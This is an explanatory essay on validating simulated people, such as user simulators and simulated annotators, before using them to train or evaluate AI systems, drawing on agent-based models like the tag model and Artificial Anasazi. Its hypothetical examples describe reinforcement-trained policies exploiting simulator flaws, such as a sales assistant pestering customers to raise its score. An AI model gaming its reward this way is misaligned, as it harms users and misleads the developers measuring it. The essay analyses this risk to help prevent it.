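# Validating simulated humans before using them to train or evaluate AI systems

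## What simulated people are and how agent-based modelers test them

A simulated person is a program that produces the behavior of a human in a model, a test or a training run. Economists, ecologists and sociologists have written such programs for decades to study how neighborhoods divide, how farmers share water or how stock prices move. Developers of artificial intelligence now write them too, usually by instructing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do so mainly because recruiting and paying real people is expensive and slow, while a language model can simulate ten thousand customers overnight.

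In AI work, simulated people stand in for users, raters and attackers. A *user simulator* plays the person talking to an AI system, who might ask for a refund, describe a symptom or give up halfway. It can be a *role-played user*, which is a general language model instructed to act as a user, or a *learned user*, which is a language model trained on what real users wrote. A *simulated annotator* replaces the paid rater who reads two answers and marks the better one. A *simulated attacker*, or automated red-teamer, plays someone trying to make the system misbehave, for instance by coaxing dangerous instructions out of it.

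Developers use these programs to evaluate AI systems and to train them. In evaluation, they measure how an unchanged system performs with the simulated people. In training, they change the system in response to what happens, often with reinforcement learning. The system's *policy* is its behavior described as a rule that maps situations to actions, such as a conversation so far to the next reply. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Simulated people can supply the situations, as when a simulated user writes the next message, and the scores, as when a simulated annotator grades the reply.

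Flaws in a simulation harm evaluation and training differently. If simulated customers are too patient, a system's evaluation score will be too high. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a system's performance with simulated people and its performance with real ones. Training makes the problem worse because the algorithm searches for whatever raises the score, and it can learn to exploit the customers' unrealistic patience. *Simulator exploitation* is the part of a trained policy's gain in simulated score that comes from simulator flaws that real people do not share.

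Agent-based modelers spent decades studying how to tell whether a simulated person is good enough. Most of them didn't have AI training in mind, but the question comes up before simulated people can be used for that purpose.

### A model of neighborhoods

An *agent-based model* simulates each person or household separately, and the overall result comes from their interactions. The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example in 1971, and James Sakoda published a similar model the same year. In a simple version, red and blue households are scattered over a board of squares, with some squares left empty. A household moves to an empty square if fewer than, say, a third of the neighbors on the squares around it share its color. The program repeats this check for every household until nobody moves. Every household would accept being in a local minority, yet in typical runs they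 end up in blocks where around 70 percent of their neighbors share their color.

Researchers use such a model to study how individual preferences cause patterns in a whole city. They run the program because they can't predict the result from the rules alone. This also makes it hard to tell whether a surprising result is a discovery about neighborhoods or a mistake by the modeler.

### Errors and artifacts

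Modelers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that the program does what its designer intended, from *validation*, which is checking that the simulation matches the people it represents well enough for a stated use. A program can pass verification and still misrepresent people if the designer's idea of them was wrong. A program with a bug may still be good enough for some purposes.

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) divides the problems in these models into errors and artefacts. An *error* is present when the program does something other than what its developer believes it does. In the paper's simple example, a programmer means to loop through the whole list of agents but writes code that covers only part of it. In Schelling's model, some households would then never move, and the final map might still look reasonable. A less obvious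 error comes from how computers store fractions. On most machines, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, so a rule that bankrupts households with negative balances will bankrupt some whose balance should be exactly zero.

An *artifact* is harder to find, because the program does exactly what the designer wrote down. It is a result caused by an incidental feature of the simulation that the modeler wrongly thought did not matter. Every model has core assumptions, which the modeler wants to study, and accessory assumptions, which are needed only to make the program run. In the neighborhood model, the preference for similar neighbors is core, while the square shape of the cells and the order in which households take their turns are accessory. If segregation appeared on square cells but disappeared on hexagonal ones, the segregation that the modeler had attributed to preferences would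 be an artifact.

Simulating people with a language model introduces many accessory assumptions, such as the exact wording of the instruction to "act as a customer" and the order in which a simulated annotator sees two answers. Most developers have to choose a wording and an order without a theory about either.

### Re-implementation and sensitivity analysis

One way to find errors and artifacts is *independent re-implementation*, in which somebody else rewrites the program from its description and compares the results. If the results differ, one of the programs has a bug or the description left out something that mattered. The standard example is the tag model of cooperation, whose published result turned out to depend on one line of code. Galán and colleagues recommend writing the second version in a different programming language, preferably one of a different style, so that the second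 programmer has to make the small choices for themselves.

Few published models have made replication easy. Janssen (2017), in *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models*, reviewed 2,367 journal articles from 1990 to 2014 and found that about 10 percent made the code available. Replication also can't show that a model's theory is right, because two programs that correctly implement the same mistaken theory will agree.

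*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs and seeing how much its output changes. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) say modelers should at least vary the numerical settings and starting conditions, and check how much results differ between runs that differ only in their random numbers. They also want modelers to check whether results depend on the kind of randomness used and the timing of agents' updates. Variation between runs matters because a striking result may occur only once in a thousand runs, and a modeler who ran the program five times would not know.

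To find artifacts, the modeler replaces accessory assumptions while keeping the core ones. Only conclusions that hold under every replacement can be attributed to the theory. The modeler also tests extreme cases where the right answer is obvious in advance. For example, no one should move if Schelling's households demand no similar neighbors, so any move indicates a bug.

Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace sampling, and it has revealed errors in work on well-known models. Galán and colleagues describe how two of them analyzed a 1986 model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The two showed that the model's long-run behavior did not depend on where it started, contrary to the original conclusion. The Artificial Stock Market, an influential model of traders who learn, has a mutation operator that makes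 random changes to the traders' rules. Norman Ehrentreich showed that this operator, designed to be neutral, introduced an upward bias.

### Looking right

None of these tests involves a real person. The easiest one that does is a check for *face validity*, which a simulation has if it looks plausible to a person who inspects it. *The PAVE pathway*, a guide to discussing models with both the people who built them and people who didn't, describes face validity as whether the model appears to reproduce the patterns of interest. An expert who watches a simulated evacuation can catch obvious errors, such as everyone walking into a wall.

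A simulation can look right for reasons unrelated to its use. This was already true of colored squares on a board, and it is much more true of language models. A language model playing an angry customer writes like one because its training data contain a lot of writing by angry customers, and it would write that way whether or not it also made decisions like one. Face validity is very easy to achieve in text, so it is weak evidence.

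### Right totals from the wrong people

A more demanding test compares the simulation with data, and the choice of data matters. Modelers can check the overall result, such as total sales or the share of segregated blocks, or they can check whether each simulated person behaves as real individuals do.

Suppose a shop offers a product to 100 customers and 50 buy it. In one model of these customers, 50 always buy and 50 never do. In another, each customer has a one-half chance of buying the product each time it is offered. The first model predicts exactly 50 sales, and the second predicts 50 on average. If the shop then offers the product again to the 50 who declined, the first model predicts no sales, while the second predicts an average of 25.

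*Equifinality* is the name for this situation, in which different accounts of individual behavior produce the same overall result. A little algebra shows how wide the gap is. Let customer *i* accept any offer with a personal probability p_i, independently each time. Expected sales in the first round are the sum of the p_i, which is 100 times their average, m. Expected sales in the second round, among those who declined, are the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), and this equals

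100 × (m(1 − m) − V),

where V is the variance of the p_i, a measure of how much customers differ from one another. With m at one half, V can be anything from 0 (all coin-tossers) to 0.25 (all fixed habits), and second-round sales can be anything from 25 down to 0. The first total tells the shop about m. It leaves V open, and the second round depends on V. Records of many days with the same 100 customers would help, since the coin-tossers' total would wander between roughly 40 and 60 while the other stayed at exactly 50. One day's total will not do.

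Suppose a sales assistant is trained by reinforcement learning against the coin-tossers, with one point for each sale. It will learn to repeat its offer because that raises average sales to 75 after two offers, 87.5 after three, and close to 100 if it never gives up. If real customers have fixed habits, sales stay at 50 and the assistant pesters half the customers for nothing, so all the points above 50 come from simulator exploitation. Developers might catch this with a *cross-simulator test*, which runs a policy against a simulator it was not trained with. The test works if the other simulator contains customers with fixed habits, but the policy will pass if those customers also toss coins.

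Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009), in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*, make the same point with a deliberately silly example. A modeler represents a line of people waiting for a single clerk as bugs that wander about, eat and reproduce. The bugs' lifespan and birthrate stand for the line's performance measures, and the modeler adjusts the bugs' world until the numbers match. The model then produces the correct totals even though it contains no line. The same problem occurs in economics. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 model of competing firms reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labor and wages, but Windrum and colleagues point out that conventional growth models built on quite different assumptions about firms reproduce them too.

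### Fitting the past and predicting something new

Adjusting the bugs until the numbers matched was an example of *calibration*, which means changing a simulation's settings until its output fits known data. Nearly every useful model needs some calibration, but the resulting fit is poor evidence of validity because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost anything. Windrum and colleagues call this over-parameterization, and warn that a model able to generate any result explains about as much as a random walk does. Artificial Anasazi, for example, fit history closely, but the simulated people contributed little to that fit.

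The obvious remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check whether it predicts the rest. According to Windrum and colleagues, agent-based economists did this less often than they reproduced past data. Even modelers who intend to do it can unknowingly spoil the test by looking for bugs when the output disagrees with the data and stopping once it agrees. Galán and colleagues observe that articles rarely document this process, so readers cannot tell how much of the final agreement came from using the data to guide debugging.

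Holding out data also helps only if the held-out data differ in a relevant way from the data used to fit the model. For example, if the shop made first offers to 100 new customers tomorrow, the results would fit both models. The models' predictions differ for a second offer, which would be a change in what the shop does. Anyone who wants to use simulated people to choose between actions therefore has to test how they respond to actions.

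### Several patterns at once

*Pattern-oriented modeling* helps ecologists, who seldom have much data of any one kind, get more from the data they have. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) drew on recent work in ecology to present it as a general strategy for agent-based models in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. The modeler collects several regularities observed at different levels, such as individuals, groups and whole populations, and requires a single model to reproduce them all. Many models could produce any one weak pattern, but several weak patterns together can exclude more wrong models than one precise measurement.

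*From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with crowded plants. As a stand of seedlings grows, many die, the survivors' average weight rises along a characteristic line, and their positions, random at first, become evenly spaced. A modeler could reproduce the weight line with a formula linking density to weight, but that formula wouldn't reproduce the spacing. To reproduce both, the model needs plants that have positions and compete with their neighbors for light and water, as plants in a field do. In the shop example, repeat purchases serve the same purpose as the spacing. Adding them to the list of patterns rules out one of the two models.

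The method can also be used to test simulated people. *Improving treatment outcomes in Ghana with agent-based model for diabetes patients' self-management* describes a model tested at the level of the population, the individual patient and the underlying process. At the population level, the modelers compared simulated rates of blood glucose control and medication adherence with those from an 18-month study of 1,226 Ghanaian patients and from studies in similar countries. They accepted rates that fell within the reported confidence intervals. Such work may be less common than it should be. Gallagher and colleagues found that explicit use of pattern-oriented modeling had not risen meaningfully in a decade when the number of agent-based models grew fast, although some modelers may use it without naming it.

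### How often modelers ran the tests

Heath and colleagues reviewed 279 articles, from 92 publication outlets, that reported results from an agent-based model. They checked each article for conceptual validation, which tests whether the model's rules are a sensible account of the real system, and output validation, which tests whether the model's output matches the real system's behavior. They found that 29 percent of the articles had neither, 17 percent had only conceptual validation, 19 percent had only output validation, and the remaining 35 percent had both.

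The fields that simulate people did worse than average. Both kinds of validation appeared in 27.9 percent of social science articles and 20.3 percent of economics articles, compared with 77.8 percent in ecology. Among authors who validated something, 95 percent used only non-statistical methods, mainly expert opinion and qualitative comparison, so much of this was face validity. These figures are generous, because Heath and colleagues recorded whether a check took place but not how good it was.

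The share with both kinds was rising, and averaged just under 43 percent from 2005 to 2008. The survey is also old, and Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, report substantial advances in method since. Still, modelers had good tests, and for years most of them published without running the full set, which is a reason to doubt that agent-based modeling offers AI developers a settled discipline to copy.

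### What counts as a match

This is partly because modelers disagreed about what their models should match. The economists Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta assume that some unknown real process generated the data, and that recorded history is only one of the outcomes it could have produced. The model is a second, simpler process, and validation means checking how well it approximates the real one.

Windrum and colleagues review three ways of doing this. In *indirect calibration*, the modeler keeps individual behavior close to what is known about real firms and consumers, then discards every combination of settings that fails to reproduce chosen regularities, such as the tendency of unemployment to fall as job vacancies rise. The *Werker-Brenner approach* uses data to set the parameter ranges directly, discards combinations that make observed events unlikely, and then examines what the remaining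 combinations have in common, with help from historians where useful. *History-friendly* modeling builds the simulation around the past of one industry and tries to reproduce it. Windrum and colleagues criticize all three, most often for equifinality again, since several incompatible models usually remain after the discarding. They add that the history-friendly model of the computer industry was in practice a model of IBM.

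Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, rejects the real data-generating process as a starting point, calling it "something of a mystical concept" because nobody can observe it. He prefers *companion modeling*, developed by French researchers, in which the people represented in the model help to design and judge it. His main example is a model of water use in a small catchment in northern Thailand. When its builders compared it with data, the simulated mix of crops matched satellite maps with 80 percent accuracy, and mean yields of rice, soybean and onion were at least 70 percent accurate. But they held that the best authentication was for real farmers to recognize the simulated farmers' rules as their own.

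Moss also argues that a model's good fit to past data does not justify using it to forecast. Markets, conflicts and even household water use go through sudden upheavals, and he knows of no model that has predicted one. People may also behave differently after an upheaval, so a model validated on calmer years may no longer be accurate.

Moss's positive proposal concedes too much for anyone who wants to train an AI system. He accepts that companion models represent how people see their situation, and people can be wrong about their own behavior. A developer needs to know what users will do, and a simulated user that real users find recognizable may still buy, quit or complain at the wrong moments. Moss's warning about forecasts is harder to dismiss, because a new assistant changes the circumstances in which people act, and the records available for building simulated users come from conversations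 with older assistants.

Modelers can use both kinds of check together. *Empirical validation of an agent-based model of wood markets in Switzerland* reports both. The modelers interviewed people who corresponded to the simulated agents, surveyed a larger group, reviewed the design in several workshops, and then compared the output mainly with historical observations. They focused on the amounts and prices of wood because they built the model to study wood supply and allocation.

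That last choice reflects the one principle shared by most of this literature, that validation is always for a stated use. Windrum and colleagues report a more precise version from an anonymous referee, in which validation succeeds for a given policy question if every model that fits the available observations gives the same answer. When the shopkeeper asks how much stock to bring for the first offer, both models give 50, so he doesn't need to know what customers are really like. But when he asks whether to make a second offer, one model gives 0 and the other 25, even though the evidence is the same. Likewise, a user simulator may be good enough to rank two finished assistants but unfit for training a third, because training can lead the new assistant into conversations that nobody has compared with real ones.

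## The tag model of cooperation, a published result that depended on one line of code

Biologists and social scientists have long asked how cooperation survives when helpers give something up and anyone can accept help without giving any. Common answers are that people help their relatives, those who have helped them, or those with a reputation for helping others. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, published in *Nature*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) proposed another answer. They reported that simulated agents can keep up a high level of cooperation just by helping others who resemble them in some arbitrary way. They suggested that among people the resemblance might be an accent or the color of a hat.

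### The model

The model has 100 agents. Each has a *tag*, a number between 0 and 1 that other agents can see, and a *tolerance*, a number that cannot fall below zero. Both start at random values between 0 and 1. Each generation has three steps.

1. Each agent meets P others, picked at random, and may donate to each of them. Agent A donates to agent B if |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A, where t_A and t_B are the two tags and T_A is A's tolerance. A donation costs A 0.1 points and gives B 1 point.
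2. The program compares each agent with another agent picked at random, and gives an offspring to the one with the higher score. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance.
3. With probability 0.1, the offspring gets a completely new random tag. Also with probability 0.1, the program adds a small random number (standard deviation 0.01) to its tolerance, and resets the tolerance to zero if it has become negative.

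Riolo and colleagues ran the model for 30,000 generations, 30 times for each setting. Two random tags are one-third apart on average, so at the start agents donate in about two-thirds of their meetings. Agents with low tolerance then do best, because they receive help from tolerant agents and seldom give any. In a typical run, the donation rate fell to 43 percent by generation 70. But by chance, some small groups of agents have similar tags and low tolerances. Their members help one another and multiply, and soon 75 to 80 percent of the population belongs to one such group. Eventually a mutant with a similar tag and an even lower tolerance exploits the group and founds its own, and the cycle repeats.

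The average donation rate was below 5 percent with one or two meetings per agent per generation, 73.6 percent with three, and 79 percent with ten. Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to others with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity. The agents need no memory of past meetings or information about reputations.

### Two rebuilds and a tie

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, reimplemented the program from its published description. With three or more meetings, their donation rates were within 0.2 percentage points of the published ones. With two meetings, their rate was 42.6 percent, compared with the published 4.3 percent. They then wrote a second, independent implementation, which also gave 42.6 percent, so a bug in either version was unlikely to explain the difference.

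The cause turned out to be ties. Riolo and colleagues had written that the agent with the higher score gets the offspring, which leaves open what happens when the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules. A tie could go to a random one of the two agents, to the current agent (the one whose turn it is), or to the challenger (the one picked at random for comparison). The donation rates, in percent, were:

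| Meetings | Published | Coin toss | Current agent wins | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 4.4 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |

The published figures match the rule that favors the current agent in a tie. In a program, the difference between this rule and one that favors the challenger can be as small as writing "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". Riolo and colleagues give a clue in the original article, where they offer another interpretation of reproduction in parentheses. In that interpretation, an agent copies another whose score is higher than its own, which implies that a tie changes nothing.

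Ties probably matter so much at two meetings because few agents have given or received anything by then, which leaves many scores at exactly zero. If the current agent wins every tie, no tag can spread by luck. If a coin toss decides ties, some agents leave several offspring and others none, so small groups with the same tag form by chance, and cooperation can grow from them. Much of the sharp jump between two and three meetings was an artifact of the tie rule, though Riolo and colleagues had attributed it to agents needing enough meetings to establish a dominant group.

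Their main result survived, since all three rules give 73.7 percent at three meetings.

### The line that mattered

In the original donation rule, A donates if the difference between the tags is less than or equal to A's tolerance. Edmonds and Hales then required the difference to be strictly less. The donation rate at three meetings fell from 73.6 percent to zero, and it was zero for every other number of meetings and every cost they tried.

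This change matters because the difference between two agents' tags and an agent's tolerance are often both zero. Exact ties are otherwise so rare that a theory about similarity shouldn't depend on how the program treats them. Offspring inherit tags exactly, so the population fills with agents whose tags are identical, and selection pushes tolerance down towards zero. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance still has to donate to anyone with the same tag, because zero is less than or equal to zero, whereas under the strict rule it donates to nobody. The original program therefore made it impossible for an agent to accept help from its exact copies without helping them in return, and that kind of free riding is what makes cooperation hard to explain.

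Other tests support the same conclusion. When Edmonds and Hales fixed every agent's tolerance at zero and broke ties by coin toss, the donation rate at three meetings was 75.3 percent, slightly higher than with tolerance switched on. When they instead added a little noise to inherited tags, so that offspring had nearly but not exactly the same tags as their parents, the rate was only 4.0 percent. Close similarity was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. They also found almost no donations between agents with different tags. There was a hint of this in the original article, where Riolo and colleagues reported that 97 percent of a dominant group shared a single tag ten generations after the group took over.

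Tolerance did affect donation in the original program. With tolerance fixed at zero and the original rule that ties go to the current agent, the donation rate at three meetings was zero. No two agents start with the same tag, so nobody donates and every comparison is a tie. Every agent therefore keeps its place, and groups of copies never form. Tolerance seems to have helped start the groups, while compulsory donation among copies kept them going.

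Edmonds and Hales therefore restated the finding more narrowly, saying that "compulsory donation" to others with identical tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity, provided that groups with the same tag can copy themselves exactly. They call this a "somewhat less significant" result than the original claim, which seems to understate the difference.

### The reply

The biologists Roberts and Sherratt had already found the weakness in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002). They let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, so that a cheating agent could refuse to donate even to its exact copies. The average donation rate dropped from 73.6 percent to 1.48 percent. They concluded that cooperation based on similarity was "a rule that was built into the model".

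Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced the new result and, in a reply printed alongside it, agreed that agents with identical tags always donate to each other in their model. They denied that this built cooperation in, because donation rates stay low when agents rarely meet or lose a lot by donating. They also reported that similarity can produce cooperation after all if mutation creates fewer agents that never donate, though the published reply gives no donation rates for this.

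Low donation rates in some settings are weak evidence against the criticism, because a rule that forces copies to help each other doesn't guarantee that groups of copies will form. A year later, Edmonds and Hales also showed that the low rate at two meetings was mostly due to the tie rule.

The argument about mutation is better, and later mathematical work supports it. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, analyzed a different tag model, in which cheaters can carry any tag. They found that cooperators are more common than cheaters on average if

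b/c > 1 + 2u/v,

where b is the benefit of a donation, c is its cost, u is the rate of mutations that change only an agent's behavior, and v is the rate of mutations that change its behavior and its tag together. Cooperators do well if they can escape to new tags faster than cheaters appear under the old ones.

The formula assumes rare mutations and weak selection, so it applies only roughly to Roberts and Sherratt's program. In that program, tag and tolerance each mutate independently with probability 0.1, so nine in ten mutations that turn a donor into a cheater leave its tag unchanged. This makes u/v equal to 9, which means the benefit would have to be more than 19 times the cost. It was only 10 times the cost, which fits the collapse they saw. A lower u could restore cooperation, as the reply maintained. Tags can therefore support cooperation, but the 2001 program produced it with a rule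 that made cheating impossible.

### Hidden assumptions in other models

Edmonds and Hales concluded from this one case that nobody can trust a simulation that has not been replicated. The wider record is more mixed. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had rebuilt eight well-known simulations in an earlier project, including Schelling's model of neighborhoods. Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, lists the problems they met. Published descriptions were ambiguous about the order in which agents act and about "what to do when there was a tie". In one case, 9/3 exactly equaled 2 + 1 on one computer but not on another. The three still reproduced the main relationships in all eight models, and none of the problems made a major difference to the published conclusions.

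The economist Joshua Epstein's 1998 model, the demographic prisoner's dilemma, falls somewhere in between. Its agents move around a 30-by-30 board and play a game with their neighbors. Each agent always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators both gain, two defectors both lose, and a defector gains at a cooperator's expense. An agent dies if its total payoff falls below zero, and may have offspring with the same strategy if its total is high enough. Epstein found that cooperators flourish even though agents have neither memory nor tags.

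Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to rebuild the model from its written description. Their first version showed the same general behavior but didn't match the published numbers. They then listed seven choices that were unclear or that they wanted to test, such as whether a dead agent leaves the board at once or at the end of the round, and whether newborns start at age one or at a random age. Each choice had two options, which made 2^7 = 128 possible programs. They ran every program 30 times for each of two of Epstein's settings and compared the average numbers of cooperators and defectors with his.

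In the setting without a maximum age, one of the 128 programs was statistically indistinguishable from the original. It had all agents move, then all play, then all reproduce, although Epstein had explicitly described agents taking complete turns one after another. In the setting where agents die at 100, seven programs matched. Six of them gave newborns a random age, which makes little sense for a birth. No program matched in both settings, so Epstein probably used an assumption he didn't mention, or slightly different programs for the two settings.

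Timing had the largest effects. Two programs that differed only in whether agents took complete turns averaged 804 cooperators with complete turns and 467 without. Radax and Rengs still consider the qualitative result confirmed, because cooperation persisted under widely varied assumptions. Qualitative agreement is the weakest of three standards of replication that Axelrod describes, below statistically indistinguishable results and identical ones.

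Their method settles ambiguities by seeing which interpretation reproduces the published data. Axelrod calls this "a dangerous practice", especially when there are many combinations to try. Seven programs matched the totals, a case of equifinality, so we can't tell from the totals which rules Epstein used. In the journal version of their study, *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing* (2010), Radax and Rengs add that the power of such comparisons depends largely on how much data is available.

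### What a rebuild can and cannot show

Re-implementing a model can show that a result depends on a choice the modeler thought incidental, but only if someone varies that choice. Both of Edmonds and Hales's rebuilds reproduced the main result of the tag model because both copied the "less than or equal to" from the article. If they had tested only the setting with three meetings and stopped when the numbers agreed, they would have confirmed the original claim. The mismatch at two meetings exposed the tie rule. They found the more serious problem only by deliberately changing the donation rule, the tolerances and the tags.

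None of these tests can show that the agents resemble people, because rebuilding a model helps with verification but not validation. Nobody in the dispute over tags compared the agents with people who share an accent or wear the same hats. Each of the 100 agents was a pair of numbers, and even if every version of the program had given 73.6 percent, the result would have described only those agents.

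*How Models Fail* (Arnold, 2015) reviews three decades of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet again and again. Researchers would take an existing model, change some details, show that the earlier result did not generalize, and publish. Arnold finds almost no successful application to a real case of cooperation. He cites biologist Lee Dugatkin's 1997 survey of cooperation among animals, which lists more than two dozen variants of the model but no example of one that worked. Arnold is a severe critic and is writing about a related family of models, but the tag model's history up to 2007 looks much the same.

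The same limit applies when the aim is to train an AI system. Suppose a developer trained a policy that could choose its own tag to collect as many points as possible from the agents in the tag model. It would learn to copy the most common tag exactly, because agents with that tag cannot refuse a perfect match. The policy would collect nothing in the version with the strict rule. A cross-simulator test against either of the two rebuilds would not reveal this failure, because both contain the same rule as the original model and the policy would score just as well.

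## Artificial Anasazi, a close fit to history that owed little to the simulated people

The agents in Artificial Anasazi represent the farming households of Long House Valley, in northeastern Arizona, between about 800 and 1350. The model can therefore be checked against historical evidence, unlike the tag model, whose agents represented nobody in particular. "Anasazi" is a name archaeologists have used for the ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples. These ancestors grew maize in the valley for centuries and left around 1300. Archaeologists had surveyed the whole valley and dated its house sites from their pottery, so modelers had an estimate of how many households lived there each year.

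*Understanding Anasazi Culture Change Through Agent-Based Modeling* (Dean, Gumerman and colleagues, 1998) compared runs of a first version with that survey. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) presented a second version whose population rose and fell much as the real one had. Axtell and colleagues wrote that it "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

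### The land and the households

The modelers reconstructed the land from physical evidence. Tree rings record how dry each year was, and the modelers converted dryness into kilograms of maize using a modern relationship between drought and maize yields on similar soil in Colorado. Layers of sediment show when the groundwater rose and fell. Together these give an estimated yield for every hectare in every year. The program then adds random variation because some plots are better than others.

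A household has five members who each eat 160 kg of maize per year, or 800 kg together, and it can store two years' supply. Every April it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects based on last year's. If the total won't last the year, it moves to the nearest free plot that should yield at least 800 kg. It then picks a home site near the plot, on poorer land and as close to water as possible. If there is no suitable plot, it leaves the valley. A household in its fertile years has about a one-in-eight chance each year of founding a new one, when a daughter marries. It disappears when it reaches a maximum age.

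The households have no chiefs, ceremonies, quarrels or diseases.

### Fitting the curve

*Life with the artificial Anasazi* (Diamond, 2002) reports that the first version had about six times too many people. When the modelers tried to shrink the population by changing the households, it collapsed too early. In the second version they searched over eight settings. Six were the lower and upper limits on three household traits: the age at which a household dies, the age at which it stops founding new households, and its yearly chance of founding one. The other two described the land, and set the average harvest and how much harvests varied.

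The search looked for the settings that brought the simulated number of households, X_t^s, closest to the historical number, X_t^h, over all years t. The distance between them was

E_p = (Σ_t |X_t^s − X_t^h|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this adds up the yearly errors; with p = 2, it gives large errors extra weight; and as p goes to infinity, only the year with the largest error counts. The modelers tried all three. They fitted the model to the whole record and held out no years for testing.

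The model appeared to match the historical population very closely. Diamond reported that at the peak around 1250 the valley had 1,070 people and the model had 1,040. Axtell and colleagues called variation among agents crucial to this accuracy. Diamond said it corrected the simulated population's size because households no longer all reproduced and died on the same schedule.

The calibrated settings suggest a different cause. In the best fits averaged over 15 runs, every household had a 0.125 chance of founding another, as in the first version. But the average harvest had fallen to 60 percent of its original value, and the setting for harvest variation had risen from 0.1 to 0.4. The modelers chose these two harvest settings because they made the curve fit. Diamond assured readers suspicious of models with many inputs that the inputs here were "measured ones", which was true of the tree rings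 but not of the harvest settings.

These settings have a large effect on how many households the valley can feed. In the program, a plot's basic yield is

y × q × H,

where y is the yield for that type of land and that year's weather, q is the plot's quality, which varies randomly around 1, and H is the harvest adjustment. In an ordinary year, y is 821 kg in the northern valley. With H at 1 and a spread of 0.1 in quality, about 60 percent of plots there yield the 800 kg a household needs. If H drops to 0.56, the average plot yields only 460 kg and practically none reaches 800. Raising the spread to 0.4 brings about 3 percent of plots back above the line. Anyone who can adjust both numbers can therefore set the valley's capacity at nearly any level, without touching the households.

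### The valley without its households

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the program and tested how much the simulated households contributed to the model's fit with history. He compared the full model with the valley's *carrying capacity*, the number of households the land could feed in a given year. The program calculates this by counting the plots that yield enough for one household, without simulating any household's decisions, moves or births.

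He found that the fit depended on the two harvest settings. Simulating the households' behavior brought "only a modest improvement" over assuming that the population equaled the carrying capacity.

Adding households hardly changed the land settings that gave the best fit in Janssen's *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*. The full model fitted best with a harvest adjustment of 0.56 and a variation of 0.4. Carrying capacity alone fitted best with the same two values when p was 2, and with 0.54 and 0.4 when p was 1. Janssen also gave every household the same maximum age (38), end of fertility (34) and yearly chance of founding another household (0.155), so the fit didn't need the variation among households that Diamond had praised.

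The households probably matter so little because they multiply quickly. With Janssen's settings, a household that lives through its fertile years, from 16 to 34, founds almost three others on average if food and land allow. At that rate, the population fills the valley within a generation or two. After that, the number of households mostly follows the number of usable plots, and many other rules for founding households would have the same effect.

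Carrying capacity serves here as a *null model*, which is a model that leaves out the mechanism under test. Weather forecasters do something similar when they compare a forecast with the guess that tomorrow will be like today. They often express the result as a skill score,

S = 1 − E_model / E_null,

where the two E's are the errors of the model and of the null model. A score of 1 means a perfect model, and 0 means that the extra mechanism gained nothing. The comparison is fair only if the modeler calibrates the null model too, as Janssen did. Even then the fuller model has an advantage, because it has more settings to adjust. Janssen's had three more, and some of its modest improvement may come from those rather than from any truth about households.

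A simulation of people should have to beat such a model because an overall fit doesn't show which part of the program produced it. A company might feed its real daily order numbers into a simulation of its customers and find that simulated complaints track real ones all year. If real complaints are always about 3 percent of orders, multiplying orders by 0.03 tracks them too. The match would then be no evidence that the simulation is right about what makes a customer complain, which is what an AI system trained on those simulated customers would learn.

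Failing to beat the null model doesn't prove that the simulated people are wrong. Real households may well have moved to the nearest good plot, but the population curve isn't a test of whether they did.

### Other settings and other rules

Janssen's charts show how the best achievable fit changes as a single setting varies. In *Evolutionary Robustness Checking in the Artificial Anasazi Model* (2010), Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky calibrated many settings at once using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them.

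*Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2020) lists ranges centered on Stonedahl's best values. These put the harvest adjustment at 0.64 and each person's yearly need at 185 kg of maize, compared with Janssen's 0.56 and 160 kg. The two increases nearly cancel out. For a plot to feed a household, y × q must reach 925 / 0.64 ≈ 1,445 kg under Stonedahl's values and 800 / 0.56 ≈ 1,429 kg under Janssen's, a difference of about 1 percent. The historical record seems to constrain the ratio of harvest to food need fairly well, but it can't be used to determine either one separately.

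It is even less informative about decisions. Gunaratne and Garibay left most of the model alone and let a genetic program invent new rules for choosing a farm plot. They measured each rule by its error against the historical number of households:

| Rule for choosing the next plot | Best error |
|---|---|
| Nearest plot (the original rule, after calibration) | 733.6 |
| Farthest plot, in two separate searches | 728.3 and 752.5 |
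| Best land, in two separate searches | 706.3 and 728.8 |
| A mixture of six considerations | 687.1 |

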